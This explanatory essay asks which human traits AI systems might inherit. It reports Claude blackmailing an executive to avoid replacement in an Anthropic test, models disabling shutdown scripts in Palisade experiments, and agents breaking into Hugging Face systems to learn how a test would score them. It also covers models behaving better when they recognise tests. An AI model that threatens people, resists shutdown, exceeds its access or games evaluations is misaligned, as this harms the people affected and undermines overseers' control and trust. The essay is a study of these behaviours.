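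Human writing may exaggerate how often crises end in war. A novel about a nuclear stand-off is more exciting if somebody launches a missile, and a crisis that diplomats settle quietly may leave little written record. A model trained on such writing could be more warlike than the people who wrote it. Also, nobody dies in a simulation, and people take risks in a board game that they would never take in a real war.

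### Blackmail and shutdown

In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude managed the email of a fictional company. It read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and found evidence that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan.

Boudry argues that Claude was only continuing a story. The affair was an obvious hint, and other emails in the test lamented the coming shutdown as if a friend were about to die. He quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write text that fits the story, just as it would write romantic text in a romance.

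Anthropic tested one version of this objection by asking the model, Claude Opus 4, to consider first whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. This counts against the idea that Claude was just playing along with an obvious test. But it doesn't rule out that Claude was continuing a story, since a convincing story may be easier to continue.

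Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who reports that newer models score better on tests of whether they behave as people intend. But if models behave better when they recognise a test, the higher scores may partly reflect newer models recognising tests more often.

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler experiment with no affair or grieving colleagues. It gave models a series of easy mathematics problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown program so that they could go on working.

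Two researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the experiment with clearer instructions, which said that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the models they tested stopped resisting. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from a misunderstanding about which instruction took priority. Palisade later found that some models still occasionally interfered with the shutdown even when the instructions explicitly forbade it.

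In these experiments the models' behavior seemed aimed more at finishing the problems than at surviving. This fits the argument about instrumental goals better than the idea that the machine fears death, though a model could also have learned from human writing to finish what it starts.

### Harm without hostility

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened on real computers. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, and METR investigated and concluded that their actions seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test would score them, not at stealing the answers.

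If METR is right, the agents didn't need a grudge against Hugging Face or a wish to dominate anyone to act as they did. They behaved like a student who breaks into a teacher's office to read the marking scheme, which does damage even if the student has nothing against the teacher.

The attack is weak evidence of how AI agents behave in ordinary office work, because a cybersecurity test encourages them to look for ways into computers. METR also had to infer the agents' motives from what they did and wrote. But even if the agents were playing the part of hackers, the break-in was real. Boudry similarly concedes that when chatbots' role-play works like deception, that is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

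*Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes the danger from superintelligent machines as indifference, not malice. People often do harm this way, as when a driver who has nothing against people in wheelchairs blocks a wheelchair ramp to save two minutes.

How much harm an indifferent machine would do depends on how indifferent it is and how much it stands to gain. Suppose a shortcut would do people 100 units of harm, and a machine gives that harm a tenth of the weight it gives its own gains, so the harm counts as 10 units. It will reject the shortcut for a gain of 5 units but take it for a gain of 50. Thorstad calls the second case "rapid swamping", and says that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that developers will build machines whose goals can outweigh human interests so easily.

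### Which human traits carry over

Some human traits could reach machines by more than one route, while others have no obvious route except natural selection.

| Human trait | How a machine could acquire it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding death | As a means to finish a task, or from stories | Models have resisted shutdown in tests, but much depends on the instructions |
| Gathering wealth and power | As a means to many goals | Mostly theoretical |
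| Lying and making threats | From human writing, or as a means to a goal | Models have done both in simulations |
| Keeping more than a fair share | From human writing, including economics textbooks | Common in some models and rare in others |
| Escalating a conflict | From writing about war, or as a means to win | Common in simulated crises |
| Enjoying dominance | Natural selection | No good evidence in machines |

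The evidence is strongest for lying, because it appears in several kinds of experiment and almost any novel contains examples that a model can learn from. It is much less certain that machines will seek wealth and power on a large scale, because the theorems concern ideal planners and the experiments have mostly been short.

A machine may also imitate a trait without having it. A model can write a convincing speech about the joy of conquest, just as a novelist who hates war can. The speech would be better evidence of a real desire if the model also sacrificed another goal, such as scoring points in a game, to dominate an opponent for no other benefit.

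Good traits can also carry over. Llama-3.3-70B gave slightly more to the common fund than people did, although it had no ancestors that survived by cooperating. If it learned generosity from human writing, developers may be able to strengthen that generosity by choosing different examples. Changing the examples would have less effect on instrumental goals such as staying switched on, because a machine that had never read about death could still work out that it can't fetch coffee while switched off.

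To tell the two routes apart, researchers could train one model on ordinary writing and another on writing without any stories about machines or people trying to survive. If only the first model resisted shutdown, human writing would be the likely cause. If both resisted, and did so more often when their tasks were unfinished, instrumental goals would be the better explanation.
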